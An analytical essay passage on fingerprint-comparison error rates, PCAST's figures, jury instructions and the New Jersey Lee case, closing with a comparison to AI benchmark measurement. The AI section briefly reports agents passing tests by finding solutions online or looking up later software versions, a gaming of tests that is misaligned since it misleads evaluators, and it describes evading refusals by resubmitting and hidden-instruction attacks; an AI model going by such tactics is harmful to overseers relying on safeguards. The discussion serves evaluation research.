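Other evidence is more favourable to the department. In the 2011 FBI study, five of the six false positives involved pairs that a large majority of examiners correctly excluded, and most examiners judged the sixth pair inconclusive. The FBI researchers inferred that blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion, would have caught these errors. In the 2025 study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, no two examiners made the same false identification, but examiners did repeat 15 percent of false exclusions.

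The 2025 result is weaker support for multiplying error rates than it looks. If the roughly 23 false identifications, most of them by one person, had fallen at random on the 151 different-source pairs, two examiners would have erred on the same pair only about once. No such case was found, as one would expect if errors were unrelated, but this could easily happen if they were moderately related too.

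PCAST's conclusion therefore seems right. Systematic blind verification would probably lower the false positive rate, perhaps by a lot, but nobody had tested it well enough to give jurors a number. Blind verification is also harder to arrange than it sounds, because if a laboratory sends only identifications for checking, the second examiner can guess what the first one concluded. PCAST wanted laboratories to mix in exclusions and inconclusive answers, and in 2016 it knew of no programme that did so. The FBI used blind verification only for cases it considered especially risky, such as those that depend on a single fingerprint.

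The department also argued that the FBI's verification procedures would have exposed an error rate as high as the 1 in 24 that PCAST took from the Miami-Dade study. That figure was far too high because of its denominator, but that doesn't show how many errors the FBI's procedures catch. PCAST suggested an independent evaluation to measure this.

### Hiding test items in casework

A laboratory can avoid several of these problems by mixing mock evidence into its normal casework. PCAST compares this to airport security, where inspectors send weapons through the checkpoint in ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. Examiners who don't know which cases are tests can't treat them differently or decline to take part.

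The Houston Forensic Science Center, which runs one of the largest US crime laboratories, has the best-documented blind testing programme, which it extended to latent prints in November 2016 (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Staff first studied how evidence reached each section so that the fake cases would look real (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The tests check the laboratory's whole quality system as well as the individual examiner.

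*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analysed about two and a half years of results from 376 latent prints in 144 cases. Examiners decided whether each print was good enough for a database search, then looked through the candidates the search returned. They made no false positive errors.

They missed many true sources, but this was mostly the database's doing. When the true source was on file, the search returned it among the candidates only 41.7 percent of the time, and examiners overlooked it only twice when it was there. The results depended heavily on print quality, which the researchers measured with software that scores an image from 0 to 100. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary by a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, gives these figures for 373 of the prints:

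| Quality score | Prints | Correct | Missed a source on file | Inconclusive | False positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 65 | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 45 to 65 | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Below 45 | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% | 0% |

The absence of false positives is encouraging, especially because the computer so often returned only wrong candidates. The table implies that this happened for about 150 prints whose true source was on file. If those were the only real opportunities for a false identification, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 2 percent per search. If all 376 prints count, it is 0.8 percent. Either way, the Houston results are compatible with a rate several times that of the black-box studies, and also with a much lower one.

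The results have other limits. They come from one laboratory, whose own staff prepared the tests. A laboratory that volunteers for blind testing may well be better than average. The examiners' answers were preliminary associations from a database search, not final identifications for court. The researchers included only prints that staff could have submitted to the database, and CSAFE recommends using a fuller range of images in future. The 2025 summary adds no prints to the original 376.

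Houston's firearms programme shows a similar pattern. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners made 570 determinations in 51 blind cases, with no unsatisfactory results. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the comparisons where the correct answer was an identification or an exclusion.

None of this shows how differently examiners behave when they know they are being tested. To measure that, a laboratory would have to give examiners similar prints in both open and blind tests. It would need about 7,800 tests of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the false positive rate from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. At Houston's pace of about 150 test prints a year, the blind tests alone would take about 50 years, so many laboratories would have to pool their results. In 2016, PCAST hoped that blind testing would be widely used within five years, at least in large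 laboratories, but CSAFE was still describing calls for it in 2025.

### What a court needs before applying the rate

PCAST did not want courts to wait for perfect evidence about casework, but it wanted an expert to show that the latent print is similar in quality to those in a study before applying the study's error rate to a case. It also wanted the examiner to have passed suitable tests, to report the results, and to disclose whether they recorded the latent print's features before seeing the known print and whether they knew other facts about the case.

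The first requirement is hard to meet with an overall average. An expert could truthfully testify that a smudged print falls within the range the Miami-Dade study covered, even though examiners in that study reached only 41 conclusions about the hardest prints when the true source was absent. PCAST therefore called for separate error rates at each level of print quality, preferably measured by software. The Houston results show that such software can sort prints usefully, but researchers would need many more comparisons at each level to estimate a false positive rate.

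Testing the individual examiner is necessary because credentials are a poor substitute. In the Miami-Dade study, certified examiners made wrong identifications in 0.9 percent of all decisions and uncertified ones in 1.0 percent. Experience seemed to matter more. Examiners with up to five years' experience had a rate of 1.3 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for the rest. (These rates include inconclusive answers and apparent clerical errors.)

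The tests also have to be hard enough. PCAST quotes the president of the leading US testing firm: "Easy tests are favored by the community". It could not judge the existing tests because the firms did not publish the problems. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares a proficiency test to a calibration check, which can show that an instrument is unreliable but can't guarantee correct readings in the field.

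Even a short test can catch the worst examiners. The person who made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study must have been wrong on at least 12 of about 80 pairs from different sources, or 15 percent. Someone with that error rate would have only a 4 percent chance of completing 20 such comparisons without a false identification. An examiner with a 3 percent error rate, ten times the average in the studies, would have a 54 percent chance.

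## What jurors should be told about the error rate

A competent examiner with a good print can still be wrong, and jurors need some idea of how often that happens. PCAST thought it appropriate to tell them three things:

1. Researchers have completed only two properly designed studies of the accuracy of latent print examination.
2. The false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to the other.
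3. The rate in casework may be higher, because the examiners in the studies knew they were taking a test.

PCAST wrote that an examiner's identification may be scientifically valid, provided that it comes with accurate information about its limits. It added that nobody could yet justify claiming higher accuracy.

PCAST advised the president and had no authority over courts, so its proposal on what to tell jurors was only advice. In the same passage, it called fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, and it did not find that examiners wrongly identify one print in 18. But it invited that misreading by writing, just before the proposal, that the Miami-Dade study "yielded a considerably higher false positive rate of 1 in 18", although that figure was only the upper confidence bound.

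### Why silence also misleads

Jurors who hear nothing about errors tend to assume they are very rare. The mock jurors PCAST cites put the false positive rate at 1 in 5.5 million, about 18,000 times lower than the 1 in 300 at the upper end of the best current estimates. People place similar trust in other forensic methods. Koehler reports that their median estimates for five methods ranged from one error in 100,000 for document examination to one in 10 million for DNA.

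Examiners helped to create this impression. *After Uniqueness*, an article on how forensic experts word their opinions, quotes a prominent fingerprint examiner on what colleagues routinely told courts. They said they had traced a print to one person, to the exclusion of everyone else on earth, by a method with a zero percent error rate. PCAST notes that the Department of Justice had also long called fingerprint analysis "infallible".

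There is also experimental evidence that jurors assume an examiner is proficient when they are told nothing about the examiner's proficiency. Mitchell and Garrett (2019), in *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions*, varied what mock jurors learned about an examiner's proficiency test results. Jurors who learned nothing gave the testimony about as much weight as jurors who heard that the examiner was highly proficient. Mitchell and Garrett used a nationally representative sample of American adults, so the result probably isn't limited to people who take online surveys.

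This is a strong argument for telling jurors something. It doesn't show that 1 in 18 was the right thing to tell them.

### The dispute over 1 in 18

PCAST released its report on 20 September 2016. That day, Brandon Garrett wrote in the *Washington Post* that it highlighted a study showing a 1 in 18 error rate for fingerprint comparison. He repeated the figure about six weeks later in the interview that led Christophe Champod to call it "ridiculous". In both passages, Garrett left out the FBI study's much lower figure and did not explain that 1 in 18 was an upper bound. His larger complaint was reasonable, since courts had for decades let examiners vouch for their own reliability. According to Criminal Legal News, a later paper by Garrett gives the figures from both studies.

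David Kaye sided with Champod in *On a “Ridiculous” Estimate of an “Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons”*. He wrote that an expert who presented only the 1 in 18 figure would face "withering cross-examination". He thought PCAST's pair of figures only slightly better, for four reasons:

- The FBI study was plainly better designed, so the two figures do not deserve equal weight.
- The 1 in 18 figure includes many errors that may have been clerical.
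- Upper bounds are not estimates, and PCAST's own estimates were lower.
- Verification by a second examiner, who should not know the first one's conclusion, would drastically reduce the rates.

The objection about upper bounds is hard to answer. The objection about verification is weaker because nobody has measured how many errors a blind second check would catch.

The figure's biggest fault is its mismatched denominator, which is not among the four objections. If PCAST had used only the decisions where the true source was absent, its proposed statement would have paired 1 in 306 with roughly 1 in 120, and there would have been much less to dispute.

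Kaye conceded that the step from experiments to practice is a larger source of uncertainty than the sampling error that PCAST's bounds cover. That is a good reason to warn jurors about the gap between tests and casework, but not to give them the 1 in 18 figure. That figure is too high because of a counting mistake, so it can't serve as an allowance for the gap, which nobody has measured.

### What courts have done

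No court appears to have put the figures 1 in 306 or 1 in 18 into a jury instruction or required an expert to state them. Kaye observed in 2016 that courts and lawyers had generally not considered using the error studies to explain uncertainty to jurors. In 2018, Koehler doubted that any court had told jurors the firearms error rate that PCAST wanted them to hear.

Judges have mostly considered whether to admit fingerprint evidence, and they have nearly always admitted it. Garrett reviewed more than 315 written rulings since 1993 and found only one US court that had excluded fingerprint comparison as a generally unreliable method, according to Davis Vanguard's *Court Rulings in 140 Years of Fingerprint Evidence*. But judges did refuse to let examiners claim a zero error rate.

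Courts that have gone further have usually restricted what the expert may say. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for federal judges, lists rulings that barred firearms or handwriting experts from declaring a "match". *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) suggests that judges have been more active on firearms than on perhaps any other kind of evidence. The committee note to Rule 702 calls for the judge to receive an estimate of the error rate but does not require anyone to pass it on to the jury.

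Some jurisdictions tell jurors that a fingerprint identification is an opinion. The Innocence Project (2025), which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, collected examples in a brief to the Supreme Court of New Jersey. In Massachusetts, the prosecutor must make clear that the testimony is an opinion if the expert does not. The model instruction for federal courts in the Third Circuit also refers to the witness's opinion. Georgia's suggested instruction goes further and tells jurors that an identification depends on the validity of the underlying theory and the expert's accuracy. New Jersey's only model instruction on fingerprints, from 1992, warns jurors only against assuming that someone has a criminal record because the police hold their prints.

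The New Jersey case, *State v. French G. Lee*, could produce the first jury instruction that deals with error rates. Someone burgled a restaurant in Moorestown twice in September 2018 (Rabner, 2026). A database search pointed to French Lee, and an examiner identified five latent prints from the restaurant as his. Nothing else directly linked Lee to the burglaries.

Before the trial, Lee's lawyer asked the judge to exclude the fingerprint evidence, saying that the error rate was 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in another. Both figures were upper bounds, but the lawyer presented them as plain error rates, much as Garrett had done with one of them. The lawyer also left out PCAST's conclusion that the method was foundationally valid, which the Supreme Court later added in a footnote. Neither side called a witness on the question. The judge admitted the evidence, citing more than a century of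 acceptance.

The judge's one concession was to require the examiner to use language such as "within a reasonable degree of probability" instead of claiming a 100 percent match (Cole, Garrett and Judson, 2025, *Brief of Amici Curiae the Wilson Center for Science and Justice*). Jurors received no instruction on the reliability of fingerprint evidence. The required wording does little to make up for this, because a juror who thinks examiners err once in 5.5 million comparisons can hear "reasonable degree of probability" and still believe that.

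In its *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* (2026), the State of New Jersey argued that a hearing was "neither required nor warranted". In June 2026 the state Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice Rabner pointed out that the four federal appeals rulings the State relied on all predated PCAST's report, so those courts could not have considered the error rates it highlighted. The court left Lee's conviction in place for now and took no view on what the hearing should conclude. It asked a special adjudicator to decide whether the evidence was reliable enough, recommend any limits on it, and consider whether the model jury instructions need revising.

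The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026) gave the task to Carmen Messano, a retired appeals judge, from September 2026 until March 2027 or a further order. Lee's lawyer and the Innocence Project both repeated PCAST's version of the Miami-Dade figure, and the hearing is a good opportunity to correct it.

### What the figures do to a case

The choice between 1 in 18 and 1 in 306 can decide a case. If the chance that a defendant left a print is expressed as odds, an identification changes them as follows:

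odds after = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

PCAST gives the FBI study's sensitivity as 92.5 percent. With a false positive rate of 1 in 18, an identification multiplies the odds by 0.925 × 18, or about 17. With a rate of 1 in 306, it multiplies them by about 280. The exact sensitivity matters little, since even at 80 percent the multipliers would be about 14 and 245.

The table shows the chance that the defendant left the print, before and after the identification. The last column uses the error rate that mock jurors assumed.

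| Chance before | After, at 1 in 18 | After, at 1 in 306 | After, at 1 in 5.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 22% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 74% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

PCAST offered 1 in 306 as an upper bound, but it is now close to the upper end of the best estimates. That column is therefore a fair guide to how much weight an identification deserves, if casework resembles the studies.

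Whether silence about the error rate or an exaggerated rate misleads jurors more depends on the other evidence. Silence misleads jurors most when the case rests almost entirely on the fingerprint. Suppose the other evidence gives a 10 percent chance that the defendant left the print. After hearing about the match, a juror who is told no error rate and assumes 1 in 5.5 million puts the chance about 3 percentage points too high, while a juror who hears 1 in 18 puts it 32 points too low. If the other evidence gives a chance of only 1 in 1,000, the first juror's estimate is 78 points too high and the second's is about 20 points too low.

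The table also shows why neither 1 in 18 nor 1 in 306 is the chance that a particular identification is wrong. That chance also depends on the other evidence. With an error rate of 1 in 18, an identification would be wrong 86 percent of the time if the prior chance that the suspect left the print was 1 in 100, and less than 1 percent of the time if it was 90 percent. The chance of a wrong identification is close to 1 in 18 only when the other evidence leaves the odds about even.

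Both rates also apply to single comparisons. In Lee's case, the examiner matched five latent prints to four of Lee's fingers and reported between 18 and 34 points of agreement for each. If Lee touched none of those surfaces, all five identifications were wrong. Five wrong identifications must be much rarer than one, but raising the rate to the fifth power wouldn't show how rare, because the same examiner made all five comparisons with the same suspect in mind.

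### How mock jurors respond

Jurors will not do this arithmetic, so how they react to different kinds of testimony matters. Toning down an expert's certainty has less effect than one might expect. *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) compared several ways of reporting a match. Laypeople often gave a simple statement that the prints matched the same weight as a claim of certainty with an infinitesimal risk of error. Garrett told the University of Virginia that this had surprised him, and that just hearing the word "fingerprint" seemed to be enough to convince people.

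*Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* describes an experiment in which people gave the evidence less weight when the examiner stopped short of saying that the defendant was the source of the print. Very strong language did not make them give it more weight than when the examiner simply claimed to believe or know this. Banning strong claims of certainty is therefore unlikely to change many verdicts if the examiner may still name the defendant as the source.

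Admitting that errors happen has more effect. Garrett and Mitchell found that mock jurors took notice when they heard that an examiner could be wrong, but less so if the examiner also explained how prints are compared. This is a practical problem because examiners usually do explain it. The examiner in Lee's trial took the jury through the stages of ACE-V before giving his conclusions.

Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) tested how statistical information affects verdicts. They recruited 897 people online and gave them written testimony and a judge's instructions in a mock case. The evidence was either a fingerprint comparison or a less familiar voice comparison, and some participants also read an error rate or a likelihood ratio. The odds of a guilty verdict were about seven times as high with the fingerprint as with the voice. Information about error rates reduced guilty verdicts more strongly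 for fingerprints than for voices, perhaps because people had trusted fingerprints more to begin with.

The fall in guilty verdicts is good evidence that jurors do not ignore an error rate. It is weaker evidence that they use the rate well, because the fall could be too small or too large for the rate they heard. To judge that, we would want to know whether jurors who hear 1 in 18 discount an identification far more than jurors who hear 1 in 306, as they should when the rate is 17 times as high. People who read a case alone on a screen also don't deliberate with other jurors, who might correct or mislead them.

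CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) describes a fourth experiment, on defence experts. Gregory Mitchell and Garrett asked 1,716 people how much they worried about false convictions and false acquittals, then randomly assigned them to versions of a mock trial. One version had no fingerprint evidence, and another had an unchallenged prosecution expert. In the rest, a defence expert explained the general risk of error, said the latent print was too poor to compare, or excluded the defendant as its source. All three rebuttals weakened the prosecution's evidence, but the two about the print itself weakened it more than the general warning did.

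The jurors' preference for an expert who has examined the print makes sense. The jury has to decide whether this examiner made a mistake, and such an expert can address that question directly, while a general error rate can't settle it. But many defendants cannot afford an expert, so their juries may hear only a general warning.

### Choosing the words

PCAST proposed its statement both to tell jurors that errors occur at detectable frequencies and to help them weigh an identification. The Miami-Dade study serves the first purpose far better than the second.

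One genuine mistake is enough to refute a claim of infallibility, and seven of the study's false positives looked like genuine mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on which denominator is right, how wide the confidence interval is or whether the volunteers were typical.

All of those things matter when stating a general error rate, and the study alone is a poor basis for one. A lawyer can therefore properly use it to cross-examine an expert who claims never to be wrong, but should be much more careful about using it to say how often experts are wrong.

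Jurors could hear about errors in at least four ways:

| Wording | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One figure | "The error rate could be as high as 1 in 18." | Jurors may take an extreme value for the usual one |
| A range | "It could be as high as 1 in 306 or 1 in 18." | Jurors have no basis for choosing between the figures |
| A figure with its study | "Volunteers in a test made one false identification in every 300 to 600 such comparisons." | It is longer, and jurors may remember only the number |
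| No figure | "Examiners sometimes make mistakes." | Jurors may still imagine that mistakes are almost unheard of |

Giving jurors a single figure is the worst choice, even if the figure is accurate, because it hides how much the error rate depends on the study. PCAST's range can also mislead them. Jurors who split the difference between 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 would arrive at about 1 in 34, roughly ten times the best current estimate. A range helps only if both ends are credible and jurors know why they differ.

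A warning without a number cannot give jurors a wrong error rate. The Innocence Project chose this approach. Its brief cites both of PCAST's rates to show how badly jurors underestimate errors, but its proposed instruction on the subject says only that fingerprint comparison is not infallible and that "there is a risk of error". New Jersey's existing instruction on eyewitnesses similarly tells jurors that research has shown a risk of mistaken identification. However, one error in 5.5 million is also a risk of error, so jurors who believe errors are that rare can accept the warning without changing their estimate.

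It seems best to give jurors an error rate along with a description of the studies behind it. An expert could say that in three studies, when examiners reached a conclusion about prints from different people, they made a false identification in between 1 in 600 and 1 in 300 comparisons. The expert should add that the examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, that the rate in casework may be higher, and that none of these figures is the chance that the identification in this case is wrong. If the latent print is poor, the jury should also hear that the studies contain too few conclusions about such prints to give a reliable rate.

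Who gives jurors the number also matters. The Innocence Project quotes an earlier New Jersey ruling that favoured jury instructions because they are concise, cost nothing and carry the judge's authority. That authority is a drawback when the number may need correcting. The OSAC subcommittee published a better denominator for the Miami-Dade study only three months after PCAST's report. A judge who had adopted PCAST's wording in the meantime would have given jurors a mistaken figure that no lawyer could challenge through cross-examination.

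The judge could therefore instruct jurors that false identifications happen and that a study's error rate is not the chance of a mistake in the case before them. Those two points are unlikely to need revision. The expert could give the current figures and answer questions about them. For this to help defendants who have no expert of their own, the court would have to require the prosecution's examiner to give the figures even if the defence doesn't ask.

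## Whether the same limits apply to one AI benchmark run

The figure of 1 in 18 went wrong at the first step, calculating the error rate, because researchers divided the number of errors in one group of decisions by the size of another group. AI benchmark scores can also go wrong at this step, or later when researchers allow for chance, repeat the test or apply the result to real use. But AI systems differ from fingerprint examiners in ways that make some of these steps easier and others harder.

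### What counts as a failure

Many AI systems now work as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Benchmarks usually record only whether the agent passed or failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should also read the logs of the agent's actions. They read logs from the airline section of τ-Bench and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In this section, an agent deals with simulated customers and must follow the airline's written policy. Nine tasks had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

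These errors roughly halved the score, which was the share of tasks that an agent would complete on five attempts out of five. Averaged over 13 agents, it was 20.8 percent for all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent for the 25 sound ones. Both figures equal about ten tasks, so agents almost never met this standard on the flawed tasks.

That would be expected if the flawed tasks were impossible to pass. But Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that agents nearly always failed, so removing the flawed ones was likely to raise the score. PCAST had a similar worry about removing the 35 apparently clerical errors from the Miami-Dade results. The case for removal is stronger here because an answer key that contradicts the policy is a fault in the test, whoever takes it. The language models that first reviewed the answers also did not see the benchmark's scores for them. Still, a search that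 starts from failures will find few tasks that are too easy to pass.

Reading the logs can also reveal passes an agent did not earn. Agents have found the solutions to cybersecurity tests in blog posts, and in coding tests they have looked up later versions of the software they were supposed to fix.

Refusing is the right result on a test of whether a system gives harmful answers. But when the test is whether it can do something dangerous, Kirgis and colleagues note that graders score a refusal as a failure, which makes the system look less capable than it is. Anyone who later finds a way around the refusal can use the system's full capability.

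The reverse problem affects AgentHarm, one of four agent-safety benchmarks run on up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails through incompetence counts as safe.

Unusable answers are the nearest equivalent to an examiner's inconclusive ones. InjecAgent, another of the four benchmarks, hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. Between 38.7 and 100 percent of a model's answers were usable, and the score covers only those. Suppose a model gives usable answers to 116 of 300 items and resists the attack in all of them. It scores 100 percent, but if the attack succeeded on the other 184 items, the true figure would be 39 percent. Wang and colleagues sensibly calculated the results both ways.

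A badly chosen score can reward a system that makes no judgement. In R-Judge, another of the four, a model labels 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Because 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

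A benchmark result also depends on whether responses or prompts are counted. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, asking each question three times under each of four conditions. With web search off, the model refused to answer a bias question six times. The refusals involved four different prompts and seldom recurred, so they made up 0.5 percent of 1,188 responses but affected 2 percent of 198 prompts.

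A benchmark result also depends on the grader. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. For one benchmark, a language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Using a simple program that looks for typical refusal phrases instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

AI testers have one advantage over fingerprint researchers because they can keep a complete record and score it again under another rule. By comparing raw answers with their scores, Gringras found a software bug that had produced a false gap of 48 percentage points. Outsiders can do this only if the tester gives them the record.

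### Running the same benchmark again

Rerunning a benchmark is much cheaper than recruiting another 109 examiners, and the results can be very stable. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which the same small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The agent failed 83 tasks on all eight attempts and solved ten on all eight, so only the other 35 could have contributed to the difference.

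The uncertainty in the score is larger than about a point. According to *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, only about a third of the total variation is between attempts at the same task. The rest is between tasks, so ρ, as used earlier for the Miami-Dade decisions, is about 0.66. Four attempts at each of 128 tasks then have an effective sample size of about 170, not 512, and unlimited reruns could not raise it above 128 divided by 0.66, or about 190.

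The standard error is therefore about 1 percentage point for performance on these 128 tasks, and about 3 points for performance on similar coding tasks in general. Reruns measure how reliably a system repeats its results on the same tasks, but testers need new tasks to learn how it performs on others.

Reruns are more informative when a user depends on every answer being right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

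Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. But 86 percent is still the better guide for someone who needs the system to work every time. The five models produced at least one right answer in four tries for every group, so they lacked consistency more than ability. They probably make fewer mistakes on typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five other models had got wrong.

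Inconsistency is a particular problem for safeguards, because a user who is refused can ask again. In the test of GPT-5.3 Instant, the model answered each question three times, and its answers disagreed for 6 to 21 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark and the settings. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if resubmitting a question gets around it. The argument is sound, though six refusals are weak evidence that it applies to this model. If a system refuses a request 90 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

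### Changing the wording or the setup

Small changes to a test can change a score more than rerunning it does. Gringras found that a model scoring 90 percent on a bias benchmark can score 99 percent on the same questions without the answer options. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, removing the options raised the average score by about 20 points and changed which model ranked first. On a general knowledge test, removing them lowered the score by 9 points.

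These gaps do not show that the models became safer or less safe. A program picked out the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-text ones, so both the question and the scoring changed. But someone who sees only a final score can't tell how much of it is due to the format. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the originality of models' descriptions of alien creatures, similarly advises against comparing scores from prompts with different wordings.

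The software around a model can also affect its safety score. Developers often add a program, known as a scaffold, that calls the model several times and combines the answers. Two of the three scaffolds in the Gringras study lowered average safety scores by less than a point. The third, which split each question into parts and usually dropped the answer options, lowered them by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19.

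Most benchmark testers reach a model through an API, an interface for other programs, while most people use a website or an app. Encarnación and colleagues compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant and found these shares of correct answers:

| Benchmark | API, search off | Website, search off | API, search on | Website, search on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ (social bias) | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
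| SafetyBench (safety) | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On the safety questions, the API did better with search off and the website did better with search on. Chance could explain the gaps on the bias questions. On both benchmarks, though, answers from the API and the website disagreed with each other more often than repeated answers from either one did. The differences are modest, and a wrong answer on a benchmark doesn't itself harm anyone, but a developer who reported 88.5 percent would have described a setup that few members of the public use.

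### A second benchmark from another group

Rerunning a benchmark, however many times, does not change the choice of what to measure. This is partly why PCAST wanted several studies by separate groups. The equivalent for AI is a second benchmark with different items and a different grader.

Wang and colleagues compared the same 18 models on three benchmarks and got three different rankings. In these examples, 1 is the safest possible score:

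| Model | Completes little of a harmful task (AgentHarm) | Resists hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognises harmless behaviour (R-Judge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, but it also labeled 96 percent of harmless records unsafe and followed most of the hidden instructions. It is a small model, and its AgentHarm score may be good partly because it could not finish the harmful tasks.

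This disagreement means something different from a disagreement between the two fingerprint studies, which both measured how often examiners falsely matched prints. The three benchmarks measure different behaviours, and Wang and colleagues did not expect them to agree. They found much better agreement between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests when users try standard tricks to evade safeguards. The rank correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for the models' general knowledge, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97.

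A certifier who wants to check a benchmark result needs a second test of the same behaviour. A test of a different behaviour can help support a broader claim, but it can't confirm the first result.

Conclusions about how benchmarks relate to each other also need many models. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

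Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would separate safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concludes that such a score should not decide whether a developer releases a model. That seems right, though the interval is too wide to show that combined scores are worthless. Six models and four benchmarks are a small sample for estimating variation, much like the three fingerprint studies.

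### How well tests predict real use

Most safety benchmarks are narrow by design. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and counted these features:

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Use a fixed set of data | 89% |
| Test only for known risks defined in advance | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 79% |
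| Test a single exchange, not a conversation | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 34% |

Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harm. Yu and colleagues conclude that today's benchmarks are "an inadequate basis for asserting deployment safety". They treat their exact counts as indicative, because they classified the benchmarks by hand. The review is strong evidence that benchmarks leave a lot out, but weaker evidence about how far their scores mislead, because it counts design features rather than comparing scores with what happens in use.

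The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two studies that come closer to such a comparison. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In the other, models with strong medical benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

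The first study is more informative because it shows that a change can make a system much worse without lowering its score. The second shows that a good score does not rule out failures, which should have been expected. Judging how well the benchmark predicted real use would require knowing the rate of unsafe answers in both settings.

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) defines a benchmark as sufficient for a decision only if any two systems with the same results call for the same decision. It also proposes measuring how much more evidence would settle the decision. τ-Bench fails this test when the decision is which agent to deploy to customers. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to break the airline's policy under pressure from a persistent customer. The comparison used only 13 tasks,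 so the factor of four is rough.

The mix of requests matters too, just as the mix of cases does for fingerprints. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. They took refusal rates for the older model Claude 3 Haiku from a benchmark, and the frequency of each type of request from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results do not match their own formula, so the last column gives recalculated figures:

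| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real prompts | Not refused, as a share of all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 1 in 110 |

In the benchmark, the model was about seven times as likely to answer a sexual request as one about self-harm. In real use, it would answer an estimated 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which may well be wrong. It also ignores severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of sexual ones.

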